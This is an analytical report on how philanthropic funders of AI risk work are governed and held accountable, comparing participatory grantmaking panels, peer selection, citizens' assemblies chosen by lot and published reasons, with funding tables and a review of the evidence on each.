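# Participatory grantmaking, citizens' assemblies and published reasons as checks on philanthropic funders of AI risk work

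## What funder accountability and participation mean

A private foundation is a charity that usually takes its money from one person, family or company and gives it away as grants. Many governments exempt foundations from tax because they serve a public purpose, but the public has no formal part in choosing that purpose. In the past decade, some foundations and wealthy donors have begun to pay for work on catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Three practices could make these funders more accountable to outsiders. Panels of affected people can choose the grants, a citizens' assembly (a group chosen by lot to mirror a population) can hear evidence and recommend priorities, or the funder can publish its reasons for each grant.

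### How a funder decides, and who can overrule it

Philanthropic grantmaking usually follows a few steps. A donor puts money into a foundation, or promises it to a grantmaking organisation that serves several donors. A board, which often includes the donor, picks the causes and sets a budget for each. Staff look for people to fund, question applicants and outside experts, and write a recommendation. A senior colleague or the board approves it, and the money goes out.

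Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of work on AI risk. According to its *Our Structure*, staff investigate and recommend grants, which several legal entities then award. One of these is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Before the name change, Open Philanthropy noted that Good Ventures had no employees and relied on recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff. Tuna and Moskovitz, who supply most of the money, hold two of the four seats on the board that governs those staff, and Tuna chairs it. The other members are the chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs the charity evaluator GiveWell, where Tuna is also on the board.

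Most individual grants never need the board's attention. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now requires active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, staff approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute. They are hurrying because they think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. Any remedy that adds a step to grantmaking has to take this speed into account.

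A foundation's board can overrule its staff, and a living donor can stop giving. The tax authority can also intervene, but only on narrow grounds. In the United States, federal law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets a year and file a public return listing their grants, and it forbids deals that enrich insiders. The Internal Revenue Service can penalise breaches and, in extreme cases, withdraw the tax exemption. State attorneys general can sue over misuse of charitable money. Neither the IRS nor the attorneys general can require a foundation to favour one lawful charitable cause over another.

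Nobody else can overrule the decision. A rejected applicant has no right of appeal. A grantee can complain, but it may need another grant from the same funder. The affected public, meaning anyone whose life could be changed by the funder's choices or by the risks it works on, may never hear about the decision. A shop that ignores its customers loses sales, and a legislator who ignores voters may lose a seat, but a foundation with an endowment can ignore everyone outside it without losing any of next year's budget.

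Funders sometimes bind themselves. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who pays for AI safety work, describes a rule that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures announced in October 2026. When they invest in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies that their policy grants might affect. The rule limits a conflict of interest, but the two organisations wrote it themselves, apply it only by default, and can presumably drop it.

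### Answerability, sanction and responsiveness

Accountability means having to give reasons to others who can respond with consequences. The scholar Mark Bovens put the idea as a relation between an actor and a forum, in a definition that researchers borrowed for *The role of accountability in the performance of Jazia prime vendor system*, a study of medicine supply in Tanzania. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. The United Nations, writing about governments, likewise separates the duty to explain from the power to punish. For funders it helps to distinguish three parts:

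- **Answerability** is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone.
- **Sanction** is that person's power to impose a cost, such as a veto, a lost budget or a dismissal.
- **Responsiveness** is a change in what the funder does because of what people want or object to.

A hypothetical grant shows how accountability and participation differ. Suppose a foundation pays a university laboratory $2 million over two years to test whether an AI model's instructions would help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. People who live nearby worry that there could be an accident, and that someone could use the published results as a manual.

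The foundation might publish ten pages of reasoning, hold a public meeting, answer every question, and then pay the second year's money without changing anything. This is answerability alone, because the neighbours are informed but have no power to change the decision.

Alternatively, the grant agreement might give the neighbours a vote on second-year funding, with the foundation telling them only the laboratory's name and the amount. If they vote no, the money stops, and the foundation has faced a sanction without having to explain the grant.

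Or a member of staff might see a worried post online and quietly ask the laboratory to leave the detailed protocol out of its paper. The foundation has been responsive, and the neighbours have part of what they wanted, but they don't know it and have no way to require it next time.

The last version is the reason to treat responsiveness with some caution. Lindberg's *Accountability*, a paper on how scholars have overstretched the concept, argues that accountability and responsiveness are different and that research should keep them apart. A kind donor can be very responsive and answer to no one. Still, the neighbours would care about the outcome as well as the procedure, so it matters both who can demand an explanation and whether a remedy changes any decisions. *Ways and channels for voice regarding perceptions of maternal health care services*, a study of clinics in Burundi, uses a framework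 in which responsive services need people who voice their expectations and people who can monitor and sanction the provider. Plenty of people voice their expectations to foundations, but very few outsiders can sanction them.

Accountability also depends on who receives the explanation. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, offers those who give over $100,000 access to private funds. It sends the reports on these funds to the donors without publishing them, so the people affected by the spending do not receive them. Longview says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that privacy lets it back riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects.

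The democratic complaint against philanthropy is that large donors use money favoured by tax law to act on their own ideas of the public good, sometimes on a scale that shapes research, policy and public debate. The people who live with the results can't vote them out, sue them over their choice of cause or take their custom elsewhere. The complaint is especially strong for AI risk, because the subject concerns everyone but the people who fund and staff the field come from a narrow circle. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field's culture to transhumanists, the online "rationalist" community and effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. It describes the field as an elite-led project, unlike the mass movements around climate change or animal welfare.

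### Degrees of participation

Participation can give people outside a funder very different amounts of power. At the lowest level, the funder *informs* them of its decisions. When it *consults* them, it asks for their views before deciding but is free to ignore those views. When outsiders *co-decide*, they have some of the votes. When they *decide*, they choose what the funder pays for.

Participatory grantmaking, in its broad sense, involves people who are not professional grantmakers in decisions about funding intended for their sector or community. Gibson (2018), in *Deciding Together*, a guide for foundations, defines it more strictly, requiring the funder to cede power over the grants, and over the strategy and criteria behind them, to the communities it aims to serve. Her main example is the Disability Rights Fund, which funds disability activism around the world. In 2018, half of its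 grantmaking committee were donors and half were disabled activists from the developing world, and the Fund planned for disabled people to hold the majority from 2019.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), an AI risk funder whose founding donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Manifund reports that SFF's administrators later had to explain that the panel had no decision-making power and that earlier messages had wrongly presented it as able to approve or veto grants. The panel consisted of expert organisations, not members of the affected public, but the same confusion about how much power participants have could arise with any advisory body.

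The three remedies sit at different points on the scale, and each serves some parts of accountability better than others.

| Remedy | Usual degree of participation | Answerability | Sanction | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels that choose grants | Co-deciding or deciding | Staff explain the options to the panel, but often not to anyone else | The panel can refuse a grant | High, within the budget the funder hands over |
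| Citizens' assemblies | Consulted; deciding only if the funder commits in advance | High if the funder promises a public reply to each recommendation | None, unless the result binds | Up to the funder |
| Published reasons | Informed | High | Only criticism and loss of reputation | Possible, if critics read the reasons and staff listen |

The scale does not measure the size of the decision. Residents who control every vote on a $1 million budget have full power over that budget. But if the foundation spends $1 billion a year and the donor has already chosen the cause, they control only about a thousandth of the money, for a cause they did not choose. The remit, meaning the question a panel or assembly may decide and the limits on its answer, therefore matters as much as the votes. Evidence that panels work well with small local budgets does not necessarily apply to large ones.

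### How AI risk funders choose causes

The choice of cause comes before any grant, and AI risk funders make it in an unusual way. Causeartist's *Coefficient Giving*, a short profile, lists three criteria. Importance is the size of the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort it receives relative to that size. Tractability is how far extra work would help. Effective altruists often multiply them:

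good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per 1% rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources per extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness, which can outweigh the others. An extra $1 million raises the resources of a $10 million field by 10%, but those of a $10 billion field by only 0.01%. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the money does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field.

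Importance is multiplied by probability. In a hypothetical case where AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, a programme that removed one hundredth of that risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation, even though there was a 99% chance that there was nothing to prevent. Coefficient Giving reasoned along these lines when it took up AI about a decade ago. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger described the thinking as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

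Staff revise these judgments as conditions change. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says its technical AI safety grants grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025 partly because the work had become more tractable, as better AI models made safety experiments easier to run. The letter also describes an effort to equalise returns across funds, so that the last dollar in each does about as much good as the last dollar in any other.

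The method tends to steer money away from causes that already have wide support. When Smith asked why Coefficient Giving did not spend more on the health of American democracy, Berger answered that the subject is less neglected than others. He also told Smith that philanthropy's right role includes "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument behind them but neither a majority of voters nor a market. This answers the democratic complaint directly, since it treats distance from majority opinion as the point of philanthropy. It explains why a funder might reasonably decline to hold a vote on its causes, but not why the funder should be free to keep its reasons to itself.

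Lay participants could contest importance, tractability and neglectedness to different degrees. Importance depends partly on values, such as how much weight future people deserve, and professional grantmakers have no special authority on those. Tractability depends far more on technical judgment. Neglectedness is mostly a matter of adding up existing spending, although people can disagree about which spending counts.

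### The size and concentration of the money

The November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin has the most complete list of AI risk funders, which includes Manifund itself. A dash means that the bulletin gives no figure.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Whose money, and who picks the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz; staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Holds a large stake in OpenAI; staff |
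| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Major donors, on its staff's advice |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit; staff |
| Astralis Foundation | — | 100 | More than a dozen donors; staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn, with Moskovitz from 2026; part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others; part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors; about one full-time person |
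| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; staff |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient Giving among others; staff |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | 10 | The investor Jan Beckers; a small team |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Many donors, some through regrantors, who each spend a budget on their own judgment |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Donations; one full-time manager |

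The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its share is falling because other funders' giving is growing faster than its own. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview together would still direct nearly four-fifths of the money expected in 2026.

Manifund calls these numbers best guesses from public information and warns that some money may be counted twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact and BlueDot makes grants of its own. Other errors make the numbers too low. For example, Coefficient Giving's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to the research organisation Resolution. Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is $351 million, but it covers only technical safety, security and building up the field. The 2026 column mixes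 plans, forecasts and completed rounds, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

Counting by organisation also overstates the number of donors. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and also funds Lightcone Commons, so three rows of the table depend partly on his money. Applicants rejected by one funder can try others, and the part-time evaluators may well disagree with Coefficient Giving's staff. This gives applicants, but not the affected public, some protection against one person's bad judgment.

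Coefficient Giving also funds work outside AI risk. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures will give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's global health recommendations between 2026 and 2028. Of that, $1 billion is for 2026, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI that year.

The totals for AI may soon look small. When the AI company Anthropic went public, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, or about 60 times the whole 2026 column. Much of that money will probably go to other causes, share prices can fall, and many employees who might also give cannot sell most of their stock until spring 2027. But the growth already under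 way weakens the argument that the cause is neglected. If the listed funding more than triples in a year and nothing else changes, the neglectedness factor for an extra dollar falls to less than a third of its previous value. Funders who keep expanding must then rely more on importance, the criterion on which outsiders have the best claim to a say.

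## Panels of affected people that choose grants

A foundation can share power most directly by letting outsiders pick the grants. The Chicago Community Trust did this with part of a pandemic recovery fund. According to the Council on Foundations, 20 residents, none of them a professional grantmaker, met for most of a year to divide $1.6 million among groups working on the city's West and South Sides, choosing 12 grantees from 200 applicants. The residents included the owner of a coffee-roasting business, a student intern and a person who had spent time in prison.

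A panel may consist of residents like these, the applicants, or activists who run a permanent fund. The steps are much the same in each case, and the funder can keep some of the power at every step.

### A grant round from start to finish

The funder sets a round's budget, place and broad purpose before there is a panel. In 2019 the Fund for Global Human Rights and Purposeful, a feminist organisation rooted in Africa, created a youth panel in Sierra Leone called Tar Kura. The two organisations had hoped to shift power to young people, but their staff and boards still played a key role in setting the scope. Their *We Set Out to Share Power Through Participatory Grantmaking in Africa* says that "sharing" power is the more accurate word.

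The funder's staff usually recruit the panel. The two Sierra Leone funders invited applications and selected ten young people from different backgrounds. Foundation North, in New Zealand, found ten young Pacific leaders through nominations from its community networks, according to *Participatory Grantmaking*, an evidence review by Ang, Abdo and colleagues (2023). Recruiting through contacts is common. *Sharing Power?* (Husted, Finchum-Mason and Suárez, 2021), a survey of large American foundations, found that about 70% of those that involved outsiders looked for people they already had a relationship with. By choosing the panel, a funder can influence the results without interfering in the vote. Drawing members by lot, as citizens' assemblies do, removes most of this influence.

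Practical support also affects who can serve. Only about a quarter of the foundations in the survey paid participants for their time, and 6% provided childcare. The Disability Rights Fund pays for its reviewers' personal assistants and sign-language interpreters.

The panel then needs criteria. Tar Kura's members wrote their own and put out the call for proposals. The Chicago residents wrote both the call and the scoring rubric, a sheet that lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark. The Council on Foundations says most panels do less than this. If staff write the rubric, they decide what a good application looks like, and the panel only judges how well each applicant fits that description.

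Screening can account for most of the refusals, though it gets less attention than the final vote. More than 100 youth groups applied to Tar Kura (the funders' account also gives the number as "over 130"). The panel, with help from Purposeful's staff, cut these to 25, visited all of them, and funded ten. So at least 75 groups were rejected at screening and only 15 afterward. Where staff screen alone, the panel may never see most of the applications it is supposed to judge.

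Members usually score the remaining proposals and then discuss them, and the discussion can change votes. Camden Giving, a charity in the London borough of Camden, has panels of residents choose its grants. Its *Outcomes from 5 Years of Participatory Grantmaking* describes a meeting about a community garden that most of the panel knew and liked. The members who had never been there listened to the others and voted for it too. Some programmes add a wider vote. In New York, the city health department's Health in Action project had 15 residents choose 16 finalists, who then presented their projects at a public meeting. The audience voted for nine, and the panel looked at the votes before settling the final list. The method for turning scores or votes into a budget can also change which projects win, even if the votes stay the same.

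People who know a neighbourhood or a field well tend to know the applicants. Ang and colleagues report two common safeguards against conflicts of interest. Some funds bar anyone from applying and judging in the same round, and others ask members to declare their ties and withdraw from those decisions. Both can exclude the people who know most about an applicant, such as a member who volunteers at a food bank that has applied. If staff enforce the withdrawal rule, they also gain the power to exclude a member from a decision.

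A foundation remains legally responsible for its money, which gives its board a reason to keep a veto over the panel's grants. Of the foundations that involved outsiders, 23% told Husted and colleagues that this responsibility was an obstacle. Other boards were simply reluctant, and one respondent reported "discomfort from the board in giving up control". If the board can veto any grant for any reason, the panel is only an adviser. The panel keeps more power if the funder lists the grounds for a veto beforehand, such as fraud or a breach of charity law.

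| Programme | Who picked the deciders | Who made the final choice | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar Kura, Sierra Leone | Two funders, from open applications | Ten young people | 10 grants |
| Health in Action, New York | The organisers, from applications | 15 residents, after a public vote | 9 projects |
| Pacific Future Makers, New Zealand | Foundation North, through nominations | The foundation's chief executive, on the panel's advice | Ten panel members |
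| Peer-to-Peer, Australia | The Paul Ramsay Foundation and a partner | The ten organisations that took part | AUD 1.9 million |
| Thankyou Charitable Trust, New Zealand | The trust, through its earlier grants | Several trustees and past grantees together | One location per round |

After the panel decides, the funder pays the grants, monitors them and chooses whether to hold another round. A panel does not by itself give rejected applicants anyone to appeal to, and its members owe them no more explanation than staff would. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, also publishes the documents behind its grant decisions and has a procedure for discussing or appealing them.

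All of this takes time. Chicago's round took most of a year, whereas Coefficient Giving can approve a large AI grant in under two weeks. Some panels can move faster, such as Camden Giving's, which made 75 grants through rapid rounds in April and June 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. Most went to local charities that residents might already know, but an unfamiliar research proposal would need more explanation.

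### Applicants who choose among themselves

Village Capital, which trains and invests in young companies, lets those companies choose which of them get investment. Disrupt Africa's *Peer selection best model for investing* (2015) reports that at the end of a three-month course, the entrepreneurs rate one another from one to four on six criteria, including team, product, finances and social impact. They do this face to face and must be ready to defend their ratings. The highest-ranked companies get the investment. Village Capital still chooses who joins the course and sets the criteria.

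Every participant gains by marking rivals down. The face-to-face rule is meant to prevent this, since it is harder to score someone unfairly when they are sitting across the table and have spent three months helping you. The sums are also small. According to ImpactAlpha, Village Capital invested $2 million in 55 companies in its first six years, an average of about $36,000 each, and entrepreneurs chose every company. It then started a larger peer-selected fund, which had raised $13.2 million.

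The Paul Ramsay Foundation, an Australian funder that works on disadvantage, adapted the method for charities in a programme called Peer-to-Peer. Ang and colleagues give the fullest account. The foundation invited organisations that had attended a one-day class on solving complex problems to propose projects. Members of its board and staff of a partner organisation chose ten. Those ten read one another's proposals, gave feedback, and met for a two-day workshop in October 2019, where they took turns presenting their plans and criticising each other's. They then rated the projects again and had three days to change their ratings. The five with the highest ratings each received AUD 150,000 to spend as they wished.

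The review describes the pilot as worth AUD 1 million, but the sums it lists add up to AUD 1.9 million. The five awards totalled AUD 750,000, training for the whole group cost another AUD 150,000, and a year later the foundation gave the ten organisations a further AUD 1 million to allocate.

The second sum shows what can happen when the people dividing the money are also eligible for it. The foundation encouraged the group to consider funding outside organisations, but they could also share the money among themselves. They decided to spend it on a "community of practice", a group that meets to exchange methods, for six of the ten. That may have been a good use of the money, but the evaluation had already finished, so it did not examine how they reached the decision.

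The evaluators surveyed and interviewed participants about the first stage. Almost all of the organisations believed the programme had made them better at dealing with social disadvantage. Organisations said peer review had not changed their own projects much, but they believed it had changed other organisations' projects. They also complained that the rating tools didn't suit the purpose and that taking part took a lot of time, and they noted that the group included no Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander organisation.

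Applicants can also do part of the judging in much larger competitions. For a $250 million open call in 2023, Yield Giving, the billionaire MacKenzie Scott's philanthropy, planned to have applicants rate one another first. An outside panel would then assess only those who did well. Because applicants narrow the field but others choose the winners, rivals are less likely to divide the money among themselves.

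### Funds run by their own constituency

In a permanent fund, affected people can set the strategy as well as choose among applications. Donors and activists designed the Disability Rights Fund together, and disabled activists have shaped it ever since. It began as a pilot in seven countries and grew to work in 34. William Rowland, one of its first peer advisers, had depended on grants and later became co-chair of the board. Trans activists set the strategy and choose the grants of the International Trans Fund.

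Such funds can revise their priorities as conditions change. Ang and colleagues cite a comparison of eight participatory funds in which about half reassessed their priorities at least once a year and a quarter did so whenever they saw a need. But a fund without an endowment has to raise money, which gives its donors influence even if they have no seats on the committee.

It is hard to tell how much these funds achieve. When the Disability Rights Fund began making grants in 2008, 20 countries had ratified the United Nations convention on disability rights, and by July 2018, 177 had. Diana Samarasan, the fund's founding director, told Gibson that such progress comes directly from the participatory approach. But many of those governments would surely have ratified a widely supported treaty anyway, and even if the fund's grants helped, a conventional committee might have chosen similar grantees.

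These funds also depend on an organised constituency. Disabled people had a global movement with the slogan "nothing about us without us" before the fund existed. It is much less clear whether anyone has comparable experience of a catastrophe that has not happened.

### How many foundations do this

Few large foundations give outsiders the final say. Husted and colleagues approached the 500 American foundations with the most assets, and 148 of the 489 eligible ones answered between May 2020 and January 2021. About 83% said they had involved outsiders in the previous two years, usually through surveys, focus groups or advisory committees. Only 10.5% had let grantees decide who received money, and 9.9% had let affected members of the community do so. Fewer than 10% had let any outside group decide the foundation's priorities.

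Even the 10% figures may overstate how much participatory grantmaking takes place. The survey asked whether foundations did these things, not how much of their money was involved, so a foundation that let residents allocate a single small fund would count the same as one that let them allocate its whole budget. The response rate was 30%, and foundations proud of their participatory work had more reason to answer. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents, but weighting cannot fully remove this kind of self-selection.

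Of the foundations that involved outsiders, 88% said they wanted more effective grants, while only 45% said they wanted to shift power to the people most affected. Although most wanted more effective grants, 70% of the foundations did not evaluate the results, and most of that group had no interest in doing so. One respondent said the benefit of outsiders' insight and diversity was "self-evident".

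### Whether panels choose better grants

The most careful review of the evidence is by Ang and colleagues for the Centre for Evidence and Implementation, an Australian research organisation. They searched academic databases such as Scopus for phrases including "participatory grantmaking" and "community led grantmaking". Because most funders publish their experiences on their own websites, they also searched Google and foundations' sites and followed up suggestions from two in-house experts. They excluded only material that did not discuss the subject in substance. They found six academic papers, and most of the other material was opinion from people who practise participatory grantmaking and believe in it.

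They concluded that the evidence "does not support or disprove" the claim that panels distribute money more effectively than other methods or produce more innovative solutions. They also could not say whether panels use resources more efficiently, or which kind of panel works best. The Paul Ramsay Foundation paid for the review, and two of its five authors had helped to design and run Peer-to-Peer. Their caution is more convincing because they had reason to hope for a better result.

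The review lists five promising benefits. Panels may improve relationships between funders and communities, help participants meet each other, teach people how grantmaking works, let funders adapt faster, and make decisions more transparent. Most of these benefit the participants. Gibson distinguishes between good funding decisions and a greater sense of agency among participants, and the evidence is mostly about agency. A funder could reasonably set up a panel just to give participants that sense of agency, but this would be a weak reason if the money is meant to prevent a disaster.

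Evaluations of single programmes also tend not to test whether a panel does better than experienced staff would have done with the same applications. From 2021 to 2023 the WES Mariam Assefa Fund paid for a participatory pilot in Peel Region, Ontario, with support from the Tamarack Institute, a Canadian nonprofit. Chapeau's *Evaluation Report* set out to assess whether the approach empowered communities, whether its decisions helped to meet local needs, and what the partners learned, but not how the panel compared with staff.

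Some funders make much stronger claims. Porticus, a philanthropic organisation that uses participatory methods throughout its work, commissioned a study in 2024 that found "strong and convincing evidence" that participation makes both social programmes and philanthropy more effective. The evidence consists of case studies. Many of them are not about choosing grants, such as those on prisons in Brazil and Norway and on aid run by refugee organisations.

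For grantmaking, Porticus cites two programmes. One is FRIDA, a fund for young feminist groups, where most participating groups stressed the importance of including people in decisions. This shows that participants valued participation. The other is Tar Kura, which strengthened youth organisations in Sierra Leone. But organisations that get money, training and new contacts usually become stronger no matter who chose them, so crediting the panel would require a comparison with similar groups picked by staff.

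Costanza-Chock, Selvaraj and Romanowska (2025) argue in *Who Decides Where Money Goes?* that community control of money is "measurably more effective". They wrote the review for One Project, a funder that supports all four of the organisations the review presents as examples. The strongest results come from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide part of a city's spending. In Brazil, cities that kept it up for at least eight years had nearly 20% lower infant mortality. The review compares them with cities that had no participatory budgeting in one passage, and with cities that had used it for less than four years in another.

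The Brazilian studies controlled for other economic and political factors, so they deserve to be taken seriously. Still, a city that spends taxes on sewers and clinics under elected politicians is very different from a foundation choosing among charities. The review's appendix, but not its main text, warns that studies of participatory funding seldom control for outside factors and that cities that adopt it may already have been more committed to welfare. The reviewers found no study that compared the cost of participatory and ordinary methods.

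They admit that comparisons between participatory grantmaking and traditional philanthropy are "understudied", and their evidence is often weaker than it sounds. They cite Ang and colleagues for the claim that panels may lead to more innovation and better outcomes, but Ang and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive. They also write that 88% of American philanthropies believe participatory grantmaking gets better results. That figure covers only foundations that already involved outsiders, often just by consulting them, and is the share that gave better results as their reason for doing so.

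The evidence is thin partly because people in the field have not always wanted to study results. In 2019 the Ford Foundation used a participatory process to choose research on participatory grantmaking. Ten people, seven of them experts on participation or participatory grantmakers, wrote the call for proposals and recommended nine projects. The Ford official on the committee then issued the invitations. He later wrote that, on his own, he would have put more weight on studies of how grant outcomes differ when outsiders take part. He took this as a sign that the process worked, because the choices matched what people in the field wanted. He may be right, but people who choose the research questions about their own field can avoid uncomfortable ones.

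Ford paid for one direct comparison, giving the Urban Institute $45,156 in November 2019 to test whether participatory panels prefer different grantees from those that traditional funders choose. Even a clear difference would not show which group had chosen better. A review by Ang and colleagues, published two years after that grant ended, still found no strong evidence favoring panels over other approaches.

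Village Capital comes closest to a test of results, because a company's later sales and fundraising are easy to measure. Researchers at Emory University helped it check whether entrepreneurs' ratings predicted how well their peers would do. The MacArthur Foundation's *Peer Selection and Democratizing Entrepreneurship* reports that the research covered more than 1,200 entrepreneurs. The business school ESMT Berlin describes the ratings as "on par" with venture capitalists' predictions. The review's foreword, written by two of its authors, instead says the entrepreneurs made better decisions than venture capitalists, and names the programme as the inspiration for Peer-to-Peer.

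Matching professionals would still be a respectable result, but Village Capital's raters had some relevant expertise because they ran companies and had worked alongside the people they were judging. A panel of residents choosing between technical AI safety projects would have neither advantage. Researchers also couldn't check the panel's choices in the same way, because nobody can measure a few years later how much a project reduced a small chance of catastrophe.

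### Bias

Supporters also argue that panels remove the prejudices of professional funders. In ANDE's *Flipping the Power Dynamics*, Village Capital reports that entrepreneurs can judge young companies reliably "in a way that mitigates bias". Its peer-selected portfolio was more geographically and demographically diverse than a typical venture capital portfolio. Part of that difference could come from whom Village Capital admits to its courses, before any peer rating begins.

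Camden Giving makes a similar case. It says that 70% to 80% of the projects it funds have Black or minority ethnic leaders, and attributes this to panel members who have experienced marginalisation themselves. It also says that Black grantees report being more likely to apply to Camden Giving than to other funders. If so, the high share comes partly from a different set of applicants. That is also a benefit, but it means the share doesn't show how differently a panel and a professional would judge the same proposals.

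Local panels know things that staff miss. A youth service with a good record applied to Camden Giving for funding to reach young people at risk of violence. A panel of young people with similar experience saw at once that the service's partnership with a uniformed group would keep away the people it hoped to reach. Another panel turned down a plan to take women from ethnic minorities out of London for a workshop on becoming a magistrate. Members pointed out that a London court would be a better place to learn, and that an unpaid role was impractical for many women with children or second jobs.

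The same habits can work against deserving applicants. Camden Giving argues that there is little point in funding a charity if it already works with people like the panel members and they have never heard of it, or if they know someone who had a bad experience there. Word of mouth is useful evidence about a service that depends on trust, but it also favours organisations that are already popular, and an applicant may never learn what the panel heard about it. Over the first three years of one Camden youth fund, more than half of the 43 grants were repeat awards to the same 11 organisations. Camden Giving sees this as proof of their value, since three separate panels chose them, but the panels may also have favoured organisations they already knew.

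Ang and colleagues conclude that participation shifts bias from the funder to the participants without removing it. Voting can help applicants with many friends, particularly in small communities where most people know one another, and voters may favour their own group. Ang and colleagues cite a trans group in Mexico City that applied to FRIDA for several years and never won enough votes. A staff member who noticed this pattern could correct it, but a fund that has promised to follow the vote would have to change its rules to do so. The Disability Rights Fund addresses the problem by regularly rotating its committee members, so that people with different impairments and from different regions, age groups and ethnic backgrounds get to serve.

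The voting method can also affect who wins. Wojcik, Ford and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Grantmaking*, compared scoring by rubric with popular voting in a blinded test and found that small organisations were significantly less likely to win under the rubric. A detailed scoring sheet may favour applicants who have the staff to write a polished proposal, even though it looks fairer than a show of hands. The experiment did not compare a panel with professional grantmakers, and Ang and colleagues caution that its artificial setting may have affected the results. It suggests that a funder worried about bias should test its voting rules as carefully as it chooses its panel.

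## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly replaces the funder's choice of panel members with a lottery. Political theorists call selection by lot "sortition", and ancient Athens used it to fill most of its public offices.

Governments have convened most modern assemblies, usually only for advice. Austria's climate council of 2022 produced 93 proposals. Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress, complains in *This Austrian Heiress Wants to Redistribute Millions of Dollars* (The Nation) that the government ignored most of them. In 2024 she set up her own assembly, the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung (Good Council for Redistribution), and gave it €25 million to distribute.

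### The two-stage lottery

According to a guide from the Swiss canton of Zürich, most assemblies so far have used two lotteries. In the first, organisers invite a large number of randomly chosen people to register. In the second, they draw the members from those who registered, using quotas so that the group has roughly the same make-up as the population.

For the Guter Rat, Austria's interior ministry supplied 10,000 random addresses of residents aged 16 or over. It could release them to a private project because it accepted that a council on wealth was in the public interest. *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats* (Haselmayer 2024) reports that 1,424 people registered, which was 14.2% of those invited, compared with an expected rate of about 5%. Some groups replied at far higher rates than others. The table is based on figures for 1,422 usable registrations from *Participation in the Good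 Council* (Haselmayer 2025). The number of letters sent to each group and the reply rates are estimates based on each group's share of the population.

| Highest education | Letters | Replies | Reply rate | Seats in a simple draw from the replies | Seats in proportion to the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory school only | 2,300 | 126 | 5% | 4 | 12 |
| Apprenticeship | 3,100 | 335 | 11% | 12 | 16 |
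| Vocational school | 1,400 | 172 | 12% | 6 | 7 |
| High school | 1,600 | 287 | 18% | 10 | 8 |
| University | 1,600 | 502 | 32% | 18 | 8 |

Graduates were about six times as likely to reply as people with only compulsory schooling. A simple draw from the replies would have given graduates 18 of the 50 seats, more than twice their share of the population. Quotas correct this by giving volunteers unequal chances of selection. If 12 of the 126 volunteers with only compulsory schooling get a seat, each has nearly a 10% chance, compared with under 2% for each graduate.

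The organisers set quotas for gender, age, education, employment, region, type of settlement, country of birth, income and opinion on the distribution of wealth. A computer program found many groups of 50 that met all the quotas and picked one at random, weighting the draw to keep every volunteer's chance of selection as high as possible. Across 35 categories, the chosen group's makeup differed from the population's by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The largest gap was among people with only compulsory schooling, who had two seats fewer than their share.

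Quotas can't correct for differences the organisers did not measure. Suppose 2,000 letters go to people with only compulsory schooling, and a fifth of them care strongly about the assembly's subject. If 10% of those 400 reply, and 2.5% of the other 1,600, each group sends 40 replies. Half of the volunteers then care strongly about the subject, and an education quota filled from them will reproduce that imbalance. The organisers could correct it only by asking about interest in the subject and knowing how common it is in the population.

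A low reply rate makes the problem harder to rule out. If only 5% of people had replied to the Guter Rat, in the same proportions, about 44 of the 2,300 with compulsory schooling would have registered. They could have filled 12 seats, but those members would have come from the most willing 2% of their group.

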